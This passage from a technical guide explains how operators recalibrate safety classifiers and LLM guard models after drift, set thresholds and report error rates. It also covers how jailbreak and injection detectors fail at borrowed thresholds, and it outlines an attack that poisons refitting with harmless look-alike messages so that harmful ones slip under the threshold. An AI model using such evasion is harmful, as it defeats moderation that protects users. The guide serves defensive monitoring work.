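| Beta calibration | 3 | Somewhat more than Platt | Noise at whichever end has few labels |
| Isotonic regression | As many as the data support | Hundreds around every score that matters | Scores of exactly 0 or 1, and long flat steps |
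| Histogram binning | 1 per bin | About 200 per bin | Loses the order within bins |

These numbers are rough guides. Sandoval and Topcu would reconsider the sigmoid maps in their drift monitor if they had fewer than about 100 labels or fewer than 15 in the smaller class. A random sample of 600 messages with a base rate of 1.5% would contain only about nine harmful ones, which is another reason to sample by score band.

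If the operator has sampled that way, the fit should weight each label by the amount of traffic it represents. Otherwise the average of the new scores will match the sample's base rate instead of the traffic's. With weighting, though, a few labels from the lowest band can dominate the fit. Histogram binning avoids this problem if the bins are the sampling bands.

### Why recalibration can't improve the ranking

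Temperature, Platt and beta maps normally increase with the score, so messages keep their order and the AUC stays the same. Isotonic regression and binning can create ties, but they can't separate messages that already had the same score. If a guard gives 0.05 to both a new insult and a friendly greeting, every map gives them the same new score.

Separate maps for each group are an exception, because they use information that the classifier's score doesn't contain. In the earlier example of a news site and a gaming forum, separate maps turn a score of 0.3 into 0.1 for the news site and 0.5 for the forum. Among messages that originally scored 0.3, this raises the AUC from 0.5 to 0.74.

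Wu and Resnick recommend fitting a separate calibration curve for each dataset when a classifier makes different kinds of errors on them. To do this for groups of messages, the operator has to know which group each message belongs to when it arrives and have labels from every group. A reasonable compromise for small groups is to fit one slope for all traffic and a separate intercept for each group.

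### What recalibration has achieved on safety classifiers

Vidgen and colleagues achieved the largest published improvement, reducing the Brier score of Perspective's outputs from 0.25 to 0.06 on tweets to British election candidates. Perspective's scores had been so high that almost any sensible correction would have helped. If at most 10% of the tweets were toxic by majority vote, assigning every tweet the base rate as its score would have given a Brier score of 0.09 or less.

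Vidgen and colleagues used a Bayesian method, which also estimates the uncertainty of the calibration curve. Isotonic regression gave a similar curve, within the Bayesian method's uncertainty band. The band was widest for scores between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed most, and after 1,000 labels it was narrowing only slowly. They suggest labelling more tweets in the uncertain range.

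In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) tested temperature scaling on six older open-weight language models used as moderators. The roughly 1,400 items came from seven benchmarks, and about half were harmful. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half the items and measured ECE on the rest. ECE fell to between a third and a sixth of its original value. All six models had been overconfident, and their fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. A temperature of 9 turns a score of 0.999 into 0.68.

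Llama 3.1 8B, the model with that temperature, wrongly flagged 85% of harmless items both before and after the temperature was applied. Hu writes that fitting one temperature on held-out data can give a deployment calibrated thresholds, but this works only if harmful messages are as common in the held-out data as in the traffic. If a score of 0.68 is exactly right when half of messages are harmful, the same score corresponds to about a 2% chance that the message is harmful when only 1% are.

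Temperature scaling also worked for a guard that was already good. Na reports that a single temperature cut ResponseGuard's ECE from 4.3% to 1.5%.

Liu and colleagues got much smaller improvements, probably because they fitted the temperature on one benchmark, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. XSTest has 450 prompts, made up of safe ones that sound dangerous and unsafe ones that resemble them. The team also tried two methods that need no labels. Contextual calibration corrects each score using the score that the guard gives a blank input. Batch calibration instead uses the average score over a batch of unlabelled messages. The table gives the average ECE for prompts.

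| Guard | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 26.3% | 25.8% | 29.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 22.2% | 20.0% | 24.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Aegis Defensive | 22.7% | 22.8% | 21.7% | 29.5% |
| Aegis Permissive | 22.0% | 21.7% | 21.8% | 28.7% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |

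On response classification, temperature scaling lowered the average ECE of eight of nine guards, by at most 3.3 percentage points, but raised MD-Judge's from 11.4% to 14.5%. Contextual calibration raised the average ECE of seven of the nine.

WildGuard's result shows the flaw in contextual calibration. WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, which is sensible. Contextual calibration treats this as a bias and multiplies every message's odds of harm by 199, so that a blank prompt scores 0.5. This also raises a score of 0.01 to 0.67. WildGuard's ECE fell to almost zero on the two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation benchmark, where most prompts are safe. Batch calibration has a similar flaw, since it treats an uneven mix of harmful and harmless messages as bias, so an operator whose traffic is 99% harmless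 should use neither method.

Liu and colleagues also fitted a temperature on just 100 examples from WildGuardMix's own training data. On WildGuardMix, it calibrated the scores better than the XSTest temperature in all six comparisons. For Llama Guard 3's verdicts on responses, the XSTest temperature raised the ECE from 11.1% to 13.0%, while the WildGuardMix temperature lowered it to 8.6%.

The guards remained poorly calibrated on jailbreak prompts. Temperature scaling reduced the six guards' average ECE only from 50.8% to 49.1%. Contextual calibration lowered the average more, to 43.9%, and cut Llama Guard 2's ECE from 59.6% to 35.0%. This method raises the harm scores of guards that lean towards "safe" on a blank prompt, which helps when most prompts are attacks. Aegis Defensive leans towards "unsafe" on a blank prompt, and its ECE rose from 40.4% to 54.5%.

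### Correcting for a new base rate without new labels

Under label shift, the odds formula corrects every score once the operator knows the new base rate. Two methods estimate that rate from unlabelled traffic.

Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use expectation-maximisation (EM), which repeats two steps.

1. Correct all the scores with the odds formula, using the current estimate of the base rate.
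2. Take the average of the corrected scores as the next estimate.

EM's first estimate is the old base rate. In the earlier example with two scores, the base rate at launch was 18%, and the share of messages scoring 0.9 then rose from 10% to 20%. EM's first five estimates are 18%, 26%, 31%, 34% and 35%, and later estimates settle at 38.5%.

The other method uses a confusion matrix, which records how often the classifier flags harmful and harmless messages. If it flags a share f of the new traffic, the new base rate is

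π′ = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where TPR is the share of harmful messages that it flagged at launch and FPR the share of harmless ones. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 flagged 50% of harmful and 1.2% of harmless messages at launch and flags 20% of the traffic now, so the formula also gives 38.5%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) proves that the confusion-matrix estimate approaches the right answer even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated. With two classes, it only needs the TPR and FPR to differ, but EM needs scores that were calibrated before the shift. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (2019) found that EM gave the best estimates when the scores were first corrected using an intercept for each class, which for two classes amounts to Platt scaling. Temperature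 scaling alone was usually not enough. The paper also proves that EM can't get stuck at a wrong local maximum, which Saerens and colleagues had warned could happen.

Both methods can overestimate how common a rare class is. Saerens and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data in which the classes were equally common. When one class made up 10% of the test data, EM estimated its share at 14.7% on average and the confusion matrix at 18.1%. Correcting the scores still raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% possible with the true share.

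Harmful messages are often rarer still. Suppose 1% of messages are harmful and a classifier flags 80% of those and 2% of the rest, so that it flags 2.8% of all traffic. The formula gives a base rate of 1.6% if the operator believes the FPR is 1.5%, and 0.4% if the operator believes it is 2.5%. Measuring the FPR to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 labelled harmless messages. If that much labelling is needed, it may be better to label the new traffic directly.

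### When the label-shift assumption is wrong

Wu and Resnick simulated what happens when an operator makes the wrong assumption. They created pairs of 20,000-item datasets, one old and one new. In half the pairs only the base rate changed, and in the other half each score kept its harm rate while the mix of scores changed. They labelled up to 2,000 items from the old dataset and estimated the share of positive items (the equivalent of harmful messages) in the new one under each assumption.

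| What really stayed the same | Classifier | True share | Estimate assuming label shift | Estimate assuming a stable calibration curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores within each class | Strong | 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Scores within each class | Weak | 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | Strong | 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | Weak | 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

In the last row, the wrong assumption led to an estimated harm rate of 98% when the true rate was 33%. That classifier was so weak that the harm rate rose only from about 27% at the lowest scores to 38% at the highest. Because harmful and harmless items had nearly the same scores, even a huge change in the base rate would barely move the scores under label shift. When high scores became much more common, the method could fit that change only by estimating that almost everything was harmful.

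The opposite mistake, assuming a stable curve when the curve had changed, turned a true harm rate of 60% into an estimate of 24%. An estimate that assumes a stable curve cannot exceed the highest harm rate on that curve, so it understates a large rise. With a strong classifier, the wrong assumption caused an error of at most about 7 percentage points. Both methods are therefore especially risky when a classifier has lost discrimination.

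Wu and Resnick suggest running two independent classifiers under both assumptions. The assumption under which the classifiers agree better is the more plausible one. They also suggest a more reliable check, which is to label a second sample and see which property held. Saerens and colleagues' statistical test for a changed base rate can't replace this check because it assumes label shift.

An operator can't work out the new scores from the new base rate alone. Suppose half of all messages score 0.1 and half 0.3, and the base rate rises from 20% to 30%. The correct scores could be 0.15 and 0.45, or 0.2 and 0.4, since both pairs average 0.3. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, studies this problem for banks, which often have a forecast of the share of borrowers who will default but don't yet know which ones.

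In Tasche's example, the base rate rises from 1% to 5% and the distribution of scores also changes greatly. The label-shift formula, given the correct 5%, produces scores that average 6%. If an operator finds a similar gap between the average corrected score and the base rate in a random labelled sample, something other than the base rate has changed.

The formula's scores also implied an AUC of 0.93, although the classifier's original AUC was 0.80. Tasche prefers maps with two adjustable numbers, such as Platt's, and sets the numbers so that the scores average 5% and still imply an AUC of 0.80. This avoids exaggerating how well the scores separate the classes. But it assumes the classifier still ranks as well as it used to, which a moderation team often needs to check.

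### How often to refit

An operator who collects labels every month can refit the map on all of them, on a recent window, or after every new label.

A longer window makes the maps less noisy but slower to respond. The table shows the errors for the earlier example of slow decay, in which the top band's harm rate starts at 60% and falls by one percentage point a month, and the operator labels 200 messages from that band each month.

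| Window | Random error | Delay error | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3.5 points | 0 | 3.5 points |
| 3 months | 2.0 points | 1.0 point | 2.2 points |
| 6 months | 1.4 points | 2.5 points | 2.9 points |
| 12 months | 1.0 point | 5.5 points | 5.6 points |

A three-month window is about right here. A shorter one would be better with faster drift or more labels. After a sudden change, such as a new version of the classifier, the operator should discard the old scores and rescore the old messages. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) also describes adaptive windows, which can make part of this choice automatically.

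Gupta and Ramdas (2023), in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating*, adjust the Platt map's intercept and slope slightly after each label. They prove that after n labels, the total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed map, chosen with hindsight, by at most a constant multiple of ln n. This holds for any sequence of messages, including one an adversary chose.

The guarantee has three limitations. Even in the most favourable case, it allows an average extra loss of about 0.18 per label over 1,000 labels, which is more than the whole increase in log loss in the example with three scores. Over 10,000 labels, this falls to about 0.02. The proof also requires every score to lie between 0.01 and 0.99, and most harmless messages may score below 0.01. Finally, the best fixed Platt map may itself be badly calibrated.

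To deal with that last problem, Gupta and Ramdas group the adjusted scores into ten bins and replace each one with the average of the earlier labels in its bin. This had the lowest calibration error in all their experiments, but it comes with no guarantee of calibration. Another version chooses randomly between neighbouring scores and does have one. With bins of width ε, its expected calibration error is at most

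ε/2 + 2/(ε√n),

even against an adversary. To bring this limit down to 10 percentage points takes 160,000 labels, or about 22 years at 600 a month.

They tested on four public datasets, including one on bank marketing, and sorted the data to create gradual drift. None of the datasets involved a safety classifier. On these datasets, refitting at intervals on all the data so far did almost as well as updating after each label, but it did much worse on some artificial datasets. Refitting at intervals is simpler and probably good enough for a team that gets a few hundred labels a month.

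Automatic updates also risk fitting a negative slope, which reverses the order of the scores. In one demonstration, an online method did this correctly because the base model's predictions had become the opposite of the truth. In moderation, a negative slope is more likely to come from mislabelled data or an attack, so the software should stop the update and alert someone.

### Recalibrate, retrain or leave the scores alone

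| What fresh labels show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Gaps within the uncertainty bands, or too small to affect any decision | Nothing |
| Scores all too high or too low, with a slope near 1 and steady AUC | Change only the intercept |
| Wrong slope, steady AUC | Platt scaling, or isotonic regression if the curve bends and there are enough labels |
| Correct scores overall but errors in some groups | Separate maps or intercepts |
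| Lower AUC, with misjudged messages that have something in common | Retrain, then recalibrate |
| A sudden change that comes from a few accounts or one campaign | Keep the general map and treat that traffic separately |

Keeping the current map is often the right choice, because each refit adds some noise, and with few labels the noise can be larger than the error the refit is meant to correct. The operator should fit the new map on one part of the labels and adopt it only if it lowers the log loss or Brier score on the rest. Sandoval and Topcu permanently assign each labelled item to either training or calibration.

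Recalibration can also be a stopgap before retraining. If top scores of about 0.9 are now right only 65% of the time, recalibration can lower them to 0.65 while the developers work on the classifier. But the new map covers only the kinds of message in the sample. Franck and colleagues left birds and planes out of both the training and the recalibration data of an image classifier. The recalibrated scores passed the monitoring test until those images appeared, and then lost their calibration. The operator also needs a new map after retraining, because training can change a guard's calibration, as it did in Pinneri and Louizos's experiments.

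The last row of the table matters most for safety classifiers. Suppose an attack raises the base rate from 2% to 10% for a week, and the operator refits the intercept on that week's labels. The refitted map multiplies every message's odds of harm by 5.4. Once the attack ends, a message with a 20% chance of being harmful gets a score of 0.58, and the system may start blocking ordinary users.

Attackers could also exploit refitting. Suppose 1,000 messages a month score 0.9 and 900 of them are harmful. An attacker sends another 1,000 harmless messages a month, written to get the same score. The harm rate at that score drops to 45%, and the next refit changes 0.9 to 0.45. That is the correct probability for the mixture, but if the operator blocks messages above 0.8, the 900 harmful messages a month now get through.

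The operator can limit the damage with a separate map for suspicious accounts or a cap on how many labels in the sample can come from one account or campaign. The operator can also wait for a second sample a week or two later before changing the general map. If the attack is too serious to wait, a temporary map with a fixed end date is safer than a permanent one.

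## Reset thresholds, keep versions and report error rates

Recalibrated scores affect decisions only through a threshold. An operator can choose one by weighing the harm of missing a harmful message against the harm of flagging a harmless one, or by limiting the share of harmless messages that the classifier may flag. The first method works only while the scores are calibrated, whereas the second doesn't need calibrated scores but fails when harmless traffic changes.

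### Set a threshold by cost

Suppose a message has a probability p of being harmful. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Blocking the message has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and letting it through has an expected cost of p × M. Blocking is cheaper when

(1 − p) × F < p × M,

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M).

The right-hand side is the threshold t, which depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, t is 0.1. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, t is 0.8. Coral Project's default threshold of 0.8 therefore suits a site that considers one wrongly rejected comment as bad as four toxic ones that get through, provided the scores are calibrated for that site.

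The operator can also send a message to human review. Suppose a review costs R and the reviewer always decides correctly. Review is then cheaper than letting the message through if p > R/M, and cheaper than blocking it if p < 1 − R/F. If a miss costs €20, a false alarm €5 and a review €0.50, the operator should let messages through when p is below 0.025, block them when p is above 0.9 and send the rest to a reviewer.

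### What an old threshold costs after scores drift

The earlier example with three scores shows how much harm drift can do. Suppose the operator blocks messages scored above 0.8 and gives each false alarm a weight of 4 and each miss a weight of 1.

| Per 1,000 messages | Launch | Later, old scores | Later, recalibrated scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages blocked | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Harmless messages blocked | 10 | 35 | 0 |
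| Harmful messages let through | 130 | 155 | 220 |
| Total cost | 170 | 295 | 220 |

Switching the classifier off would also give a loss of 220, because all 220 harmful messages would get through. At launch the classifier reduced the loss by 50, but later it made the loss higher than it would have been with no classifier. Recalibration removes that extra loss but can't restore the original reduction, because the classifier no longer separates out any group of messages that is at least 80% harmful.

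The operator can correct either the scores or the threshold, but not both. When the base rate falls from 6% to 2%, a message with an old score of 0.9 has a 74% chance of being harmful. The operator can change its score to 0.74 and keep the threshold at 0.8, or keep the old scores and raise the threshold to 0.926. Doing both would block only messages that are at least 92.6% likely to be harmful.

Recalibrating the scores is usually simpler than changing the thresholds. One new calibration map corrects the scores for every threshold that uses them, and each threshold can then stay the same until somebody changes their mind about how to weigh false positives against false negatives.

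### Set a threshold by a false-positive budget

A false-positive budget is the largest share of harmless messages that an operator is willing to flag. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, write the threshold for a budget α as

τ = Q₁₋α({s(x) : x in C}),

where C is a sample of harmless prompts and Q₁₋α is the score that a share 1 − α of them don't exceed. With 1,000 harmless prompts and a budget of 5%, the threshold leaves 50 of them above it.

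This rule uses only the order of the scores, so they don't have to be probabilities. Under label shift the false positive rate also stays the same, since it is calculated only from harmless messages. But the budget doesn't determine what share of flags are correct. If a classifier catches 80% of harmful messages and flags 5% of harmless ones, 64% of its flags are correct when 10% of messages are harmful, but only 14% are correct when 1% of messages are harmful.

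A classifier can exceed its false-alarm budget when harmless messages start to score higher, for example because a new product attracts users who paste in long pieces of code. Checking the false-alarm rate takes few labels. Suppose a classifier flags 20,000 of a million messages, and 150 of 200 randomly chosen flags are harmless. That implies about 15,000 false alarms, or roughly 1.5% of all harmless messages, with a 95% range of about 1.4% to 1.6%. The operator doesn't need labels for unflagged messages unless harm is common.

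Calibrated scores still help an operator judge whether a review budget is sensible. Suppose reviewers can read 2,000 messages a day, so the operator sends them the 2,000 with the highest scores. If the last of these has a calibrated score of 0.3, messages with nearly a 30% chance of being harmful go unread. By the costs above, any message scoring over 0.025 is worth reviewing, so the operator should hire more reviewers.

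### Old thresholds on new traffic

Tehabsim and colleagues tested whether a budget set on one collection of prompts holds on another. Four of their detectors use a language model's internal computations to detect jailbreaks, and a fifth measures how improbable the text is. They ran each detector with four older open-weight language models and set a 5% budget using 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the resulting thresholds to harmless prompts from real chatbot users.

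The detectors exceeded the budget in 19 of 20 combinations on each of two collections of real prompts. MTK, the detector the researchers studied most closely, flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless prompts in one collection, ToxicChat. With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could explain rates up to about 9%, but most results were higher.

This is partly because MTK and one other detector also used Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, so such prompts scored unusually low. However, detectors that didn't use Dolly this way also exceeded the budget.

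Setting the threshold on about 1,000 real prompts lowered MTK's false positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. It also showed how much of the earlier detection rate had depended on excess false alarms. The table gives MTK's results with Llama 2.

| Prompts used to set the threshold | Harmless real prompts flagged | Jailbreaks caught, average of 12 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Curated | 23.6% | 96.5% |
| From real users | 5.4% | 57.0% |

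A small change in the threshold can also greatly change how many attacks a detector catches. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11.4% of one kind of jailbreak at a false positive rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. Most of these attacks evidently scored just below the higher threshold. Before fixing a false positive budget, an operator should therefore plot the detection rate for each kind of attack at slightly higher and lower budgets. With a budget of 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 41.6% of jailbreaks on average.

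Xiao used a stricter rule for the copied-text classifier that wrongly flagged so many legitimate replies. For each of the two OpenAI models, the rule set the threshold just above the fourth-highest score among 192 harmless replies, which allows at most three alerts. The classifier flagged none of these replies, so the four highest scores must have been tied. On 192 new harmless replies from each model, it flagged 15 of GPT-6 Luna's (7.8%) and 69 of GPT-6.1 Sol's (35.9%).

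Zero alerts among 192 independent replies would suggest an alert rate below 1.6%. But these replies came from only 24 request templates. If replies to the same template behave alike, the evidence is closer to 24 observations, and zero alerts in 24 is compatible with a rate of up to about 12%. Chance might explain Luna's result, but not Sol's. Because the new replies used both different templates and differently formatted source records, the experiment can't show which change mattered.

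With the stricter threshold, the classifier also caught only 1 of the 19 harmful Luna outputs, down from 11. The classifier measures how closely a reply resembles the records the agent has read, so a quotation the user asked for can score higher than a reworded malicious instruction, and moving the threshold can't fix that. Half of the harmless test replies were quotations or reused templates, so the false alarm rates don't apply to ordinary email.

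Thresholds for human review have the same problem, as the earlier *UniGuard* example shows. The plan was for the guard to decide at least 80% of items by itself. The table gives the share it actually decided on three benchmarks with unfamiliar formats or policies, along with its F1 scores on only those items.

| Benchmark | Decided by the guard, with calibration training | Decided by the guard, without it | F1 with | F1 without |
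|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 73% | 34% | 75% | 88% |
| PolicyGuardBench | 78% | 42% | 67% | 80% |
| DynaBench | 76% | 41% | 82% | 85% |

Without calibration training, the guard did better on the items it decided, partly because it decided only those it was most confident about. But an operator who had hired reviewers for only the planned 20% of items would soon have a large backlog.

All three studies compare different collections of text, not the same traffic at different dates, so they don't show how quickly a threshold goes out of date. But they are good evidence that an operator should test a borrowed threshold on local traffic before using it.

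### Keep versions and compare them on the same traffic

An operator should request a dated version of a classifier when the provider offers one, because unannounced updates like Perspective's can suddenly change the classifier's decisions. Some providers offer only an alias. Xiao notes that the language models in the copied-text experiment had only aliases, so someone who repeats the experiment later may get different models under the same names.

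A version number should cover any reference examples the classifier uses, as well as the prompt and written policy, because adding even a few examples to catch a new attack can substantially change what the classifier detects. When Tehabsim and colleagues changed only MTK's reference examples for the model Mistral, the detection rate for one kind of attack varied from 0% to 100% on the same prompts. With Llama 3, adding examples of that attack raised its detection rate from 0.2% to 100% but lowered the average rate for the other 11 kinds from 78.5% to 72.7%.

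Before switching, the operator can run the old and new versions on the same live traffic while only the old one makes decisions. Suppose the old version flags 2,000 of 100,000 messages at a threshold of 0.8, and the new version flags the same number at 0.62. Both flag the same 1,500 messages, so each also flags 500 that the other doesn't. The operator labels 100 messages from each set of 500.

| Flagged by | Messages | Labelled | Harmful among labelled | Estimated harmful |
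|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both versions | 1,500 | 0 | Not needed | Not needed |
| Old version only | 500 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
| New version only | 500 | 100 | 70 | 350 |

The new version would catch about 150 more harmful messages and raise 150 fewer false alarms. Labels for the other messages wouldn't affect this comparison, because both versions treat them the same way.

The operator should also store a map between the two sets of scores. A simple map pairs scores that the same share of traffic exceeds, such as 0.8 on the old version and 0.62 on the new one. Using it to set a temporary threshold keeps the number of flags steady on the first day, and the map also helps people read older reports. It doesn't show how likely a message with either score is to be harmful, so the operator should replace the temporary threshold once labels provide a calibration curve.

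For each decision, the log should record the raw score, the calibrated score, the threshold and the version of each component involved. Here are two invented entries for the same message, posted once before and once after the base rate fell from 6% to 2%.

| Logged item | 10 January | 10 February |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier version | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Raw score | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Calibration map | January | February |
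| Calibrated score | 0.90 | 0.74 |
| Threshold | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Policy version | 7 | 7 |
| Action | Blocked | Allowed |

If the first user appeals, the operator can see that the classifier and the policy were the same on both dates and that only the map had changed. The operator also needs the raw scores to fit a new map to old labels, and the policy version to tell whether those labels still apply. The operator should keep the previous classifier and map ready to use, and should avoid changing the classifier, map and threshold on the same day, since that would make the cause of a fault hard to find.

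### What OpenAI reports about its child safety classifier

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse, with a model card, a document that describes how a model works and how well it performs. In the card, OpenAI (2026) separates offline from online evaluation and explains how to interpret precision in online evaluation. This is more informative than reporting test-set results alone. For example, OpenAI warns that its findings for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.5 apply to a fixed adversarial test set and that the automated labels may contain errors.

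According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. Flagged images were about twice as likely to show abuse. The second figure follows from the first, because finding equally many abusive images with 52% of the flags makes each flag 1/0.52, or about 1.9, times as likely to be correct. The ratio doesn't give the precision, which could have risen from 5% to 10% or from 40% to 77%.

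In early tests of the classifier, reviewers at fal confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material, and invideo AI said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. These figures aren't comparable, because a company may not ban everyone whose image was correctly flagged. Abuse material may also be more common on one company's platform than on the other's, which would change the classifier's precision.

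None of these figures shows whether the scores are calibrated. The 72% could help test this if it were reported with the average score of the same flags. An average of 0.72 would match it, while 0.95 would mean the scores were much too high.

*OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) praises the card for its detail on the trade-off between precision and recall, which helps organisations choose thresholds. It also points out a serious disparity in the classifier's main signal, which caught about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other reported racial groups. Other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so nobody can tell whether their classifiers do better.

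Separate calibration curves could help explain the gap. If images of Black children were abusive more often than other images with the same score, their scores would be too low, and a separate calibration map might recover some of the missed cases. If the curves were the same, the classifier would need better training to recognise the abuse.

### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online services, except most small companies, to publish a report on their content moderation at least once a year. Services that moderate automatically must include "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires the largest platforms and search engines to break the accuracy indicators down by official EU language.

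Article 15 doesn't give a formula for the error rate, and different formulas can give very different results. Suppose a platform has a million posts, of which 10,000 break its rules. Its classifier removes 8,000 of those and 4,000 harmless posts, and the platform restores 600 posts after appeals.

| Possible error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless posts removed, as a share of harmless posts | 4,000 / 990,000 | 0.4% |
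| Wrong decisions, as a share of all decisions | 6,000 / 1,000,000 | 0.6% |
| Posts restored, as a share of removals | 600 / 12,000 | 5% |
| Harmful posts missed, as a share of harmful posts | 2,000 / 10,000 | 20% |
| Harmless posts removed, as a share of removals | 4,000 / 12,000 | 33% |

An error rate of 0.6% is less impressive than it sounds, because a platform that removed nothing would have a rate of only 1%. The appeal figure is also misleadingly low because many users never appeal. A useful report would therefore give the counts behind each rate.

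Even all five rates wouldn't show whether the scores are calibrated. If the platform halved every score and the threshold, it would remove the same posts and report the same errors, although the scores would mean something different. Article 15 therefore lets the public learn about mistakes at the current threshold, but not whether a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of a violation.

Platforms should also calculate the rates by counting decisions at the threshold they actually use. Xiao found that the published rates for all 21 versions of the copied-text classifier were wrong because the software had estimated them by interpolating between other thresholds. For one version, the reported false positive rate was 50%, while a direct count gave 23 false alarms among 1,500 harmless items, or 1.5%.

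To show whether its classifier is calibrated, a platform would have to publish the average score and the labelled harm rate for several score bands. For example, it might report that removed posts had an average score of 0.90 and that, in a random sample of 1,000 of them, 820 broke the rules. That gives a harm rate of 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 80% to 84%, so the scores were too high. The report should also give the dates, the classifier and policy versions, and the sampling method. A platform worried about helping people evade its threshold could publish wide score bands and give narrower ones to independent auditors.
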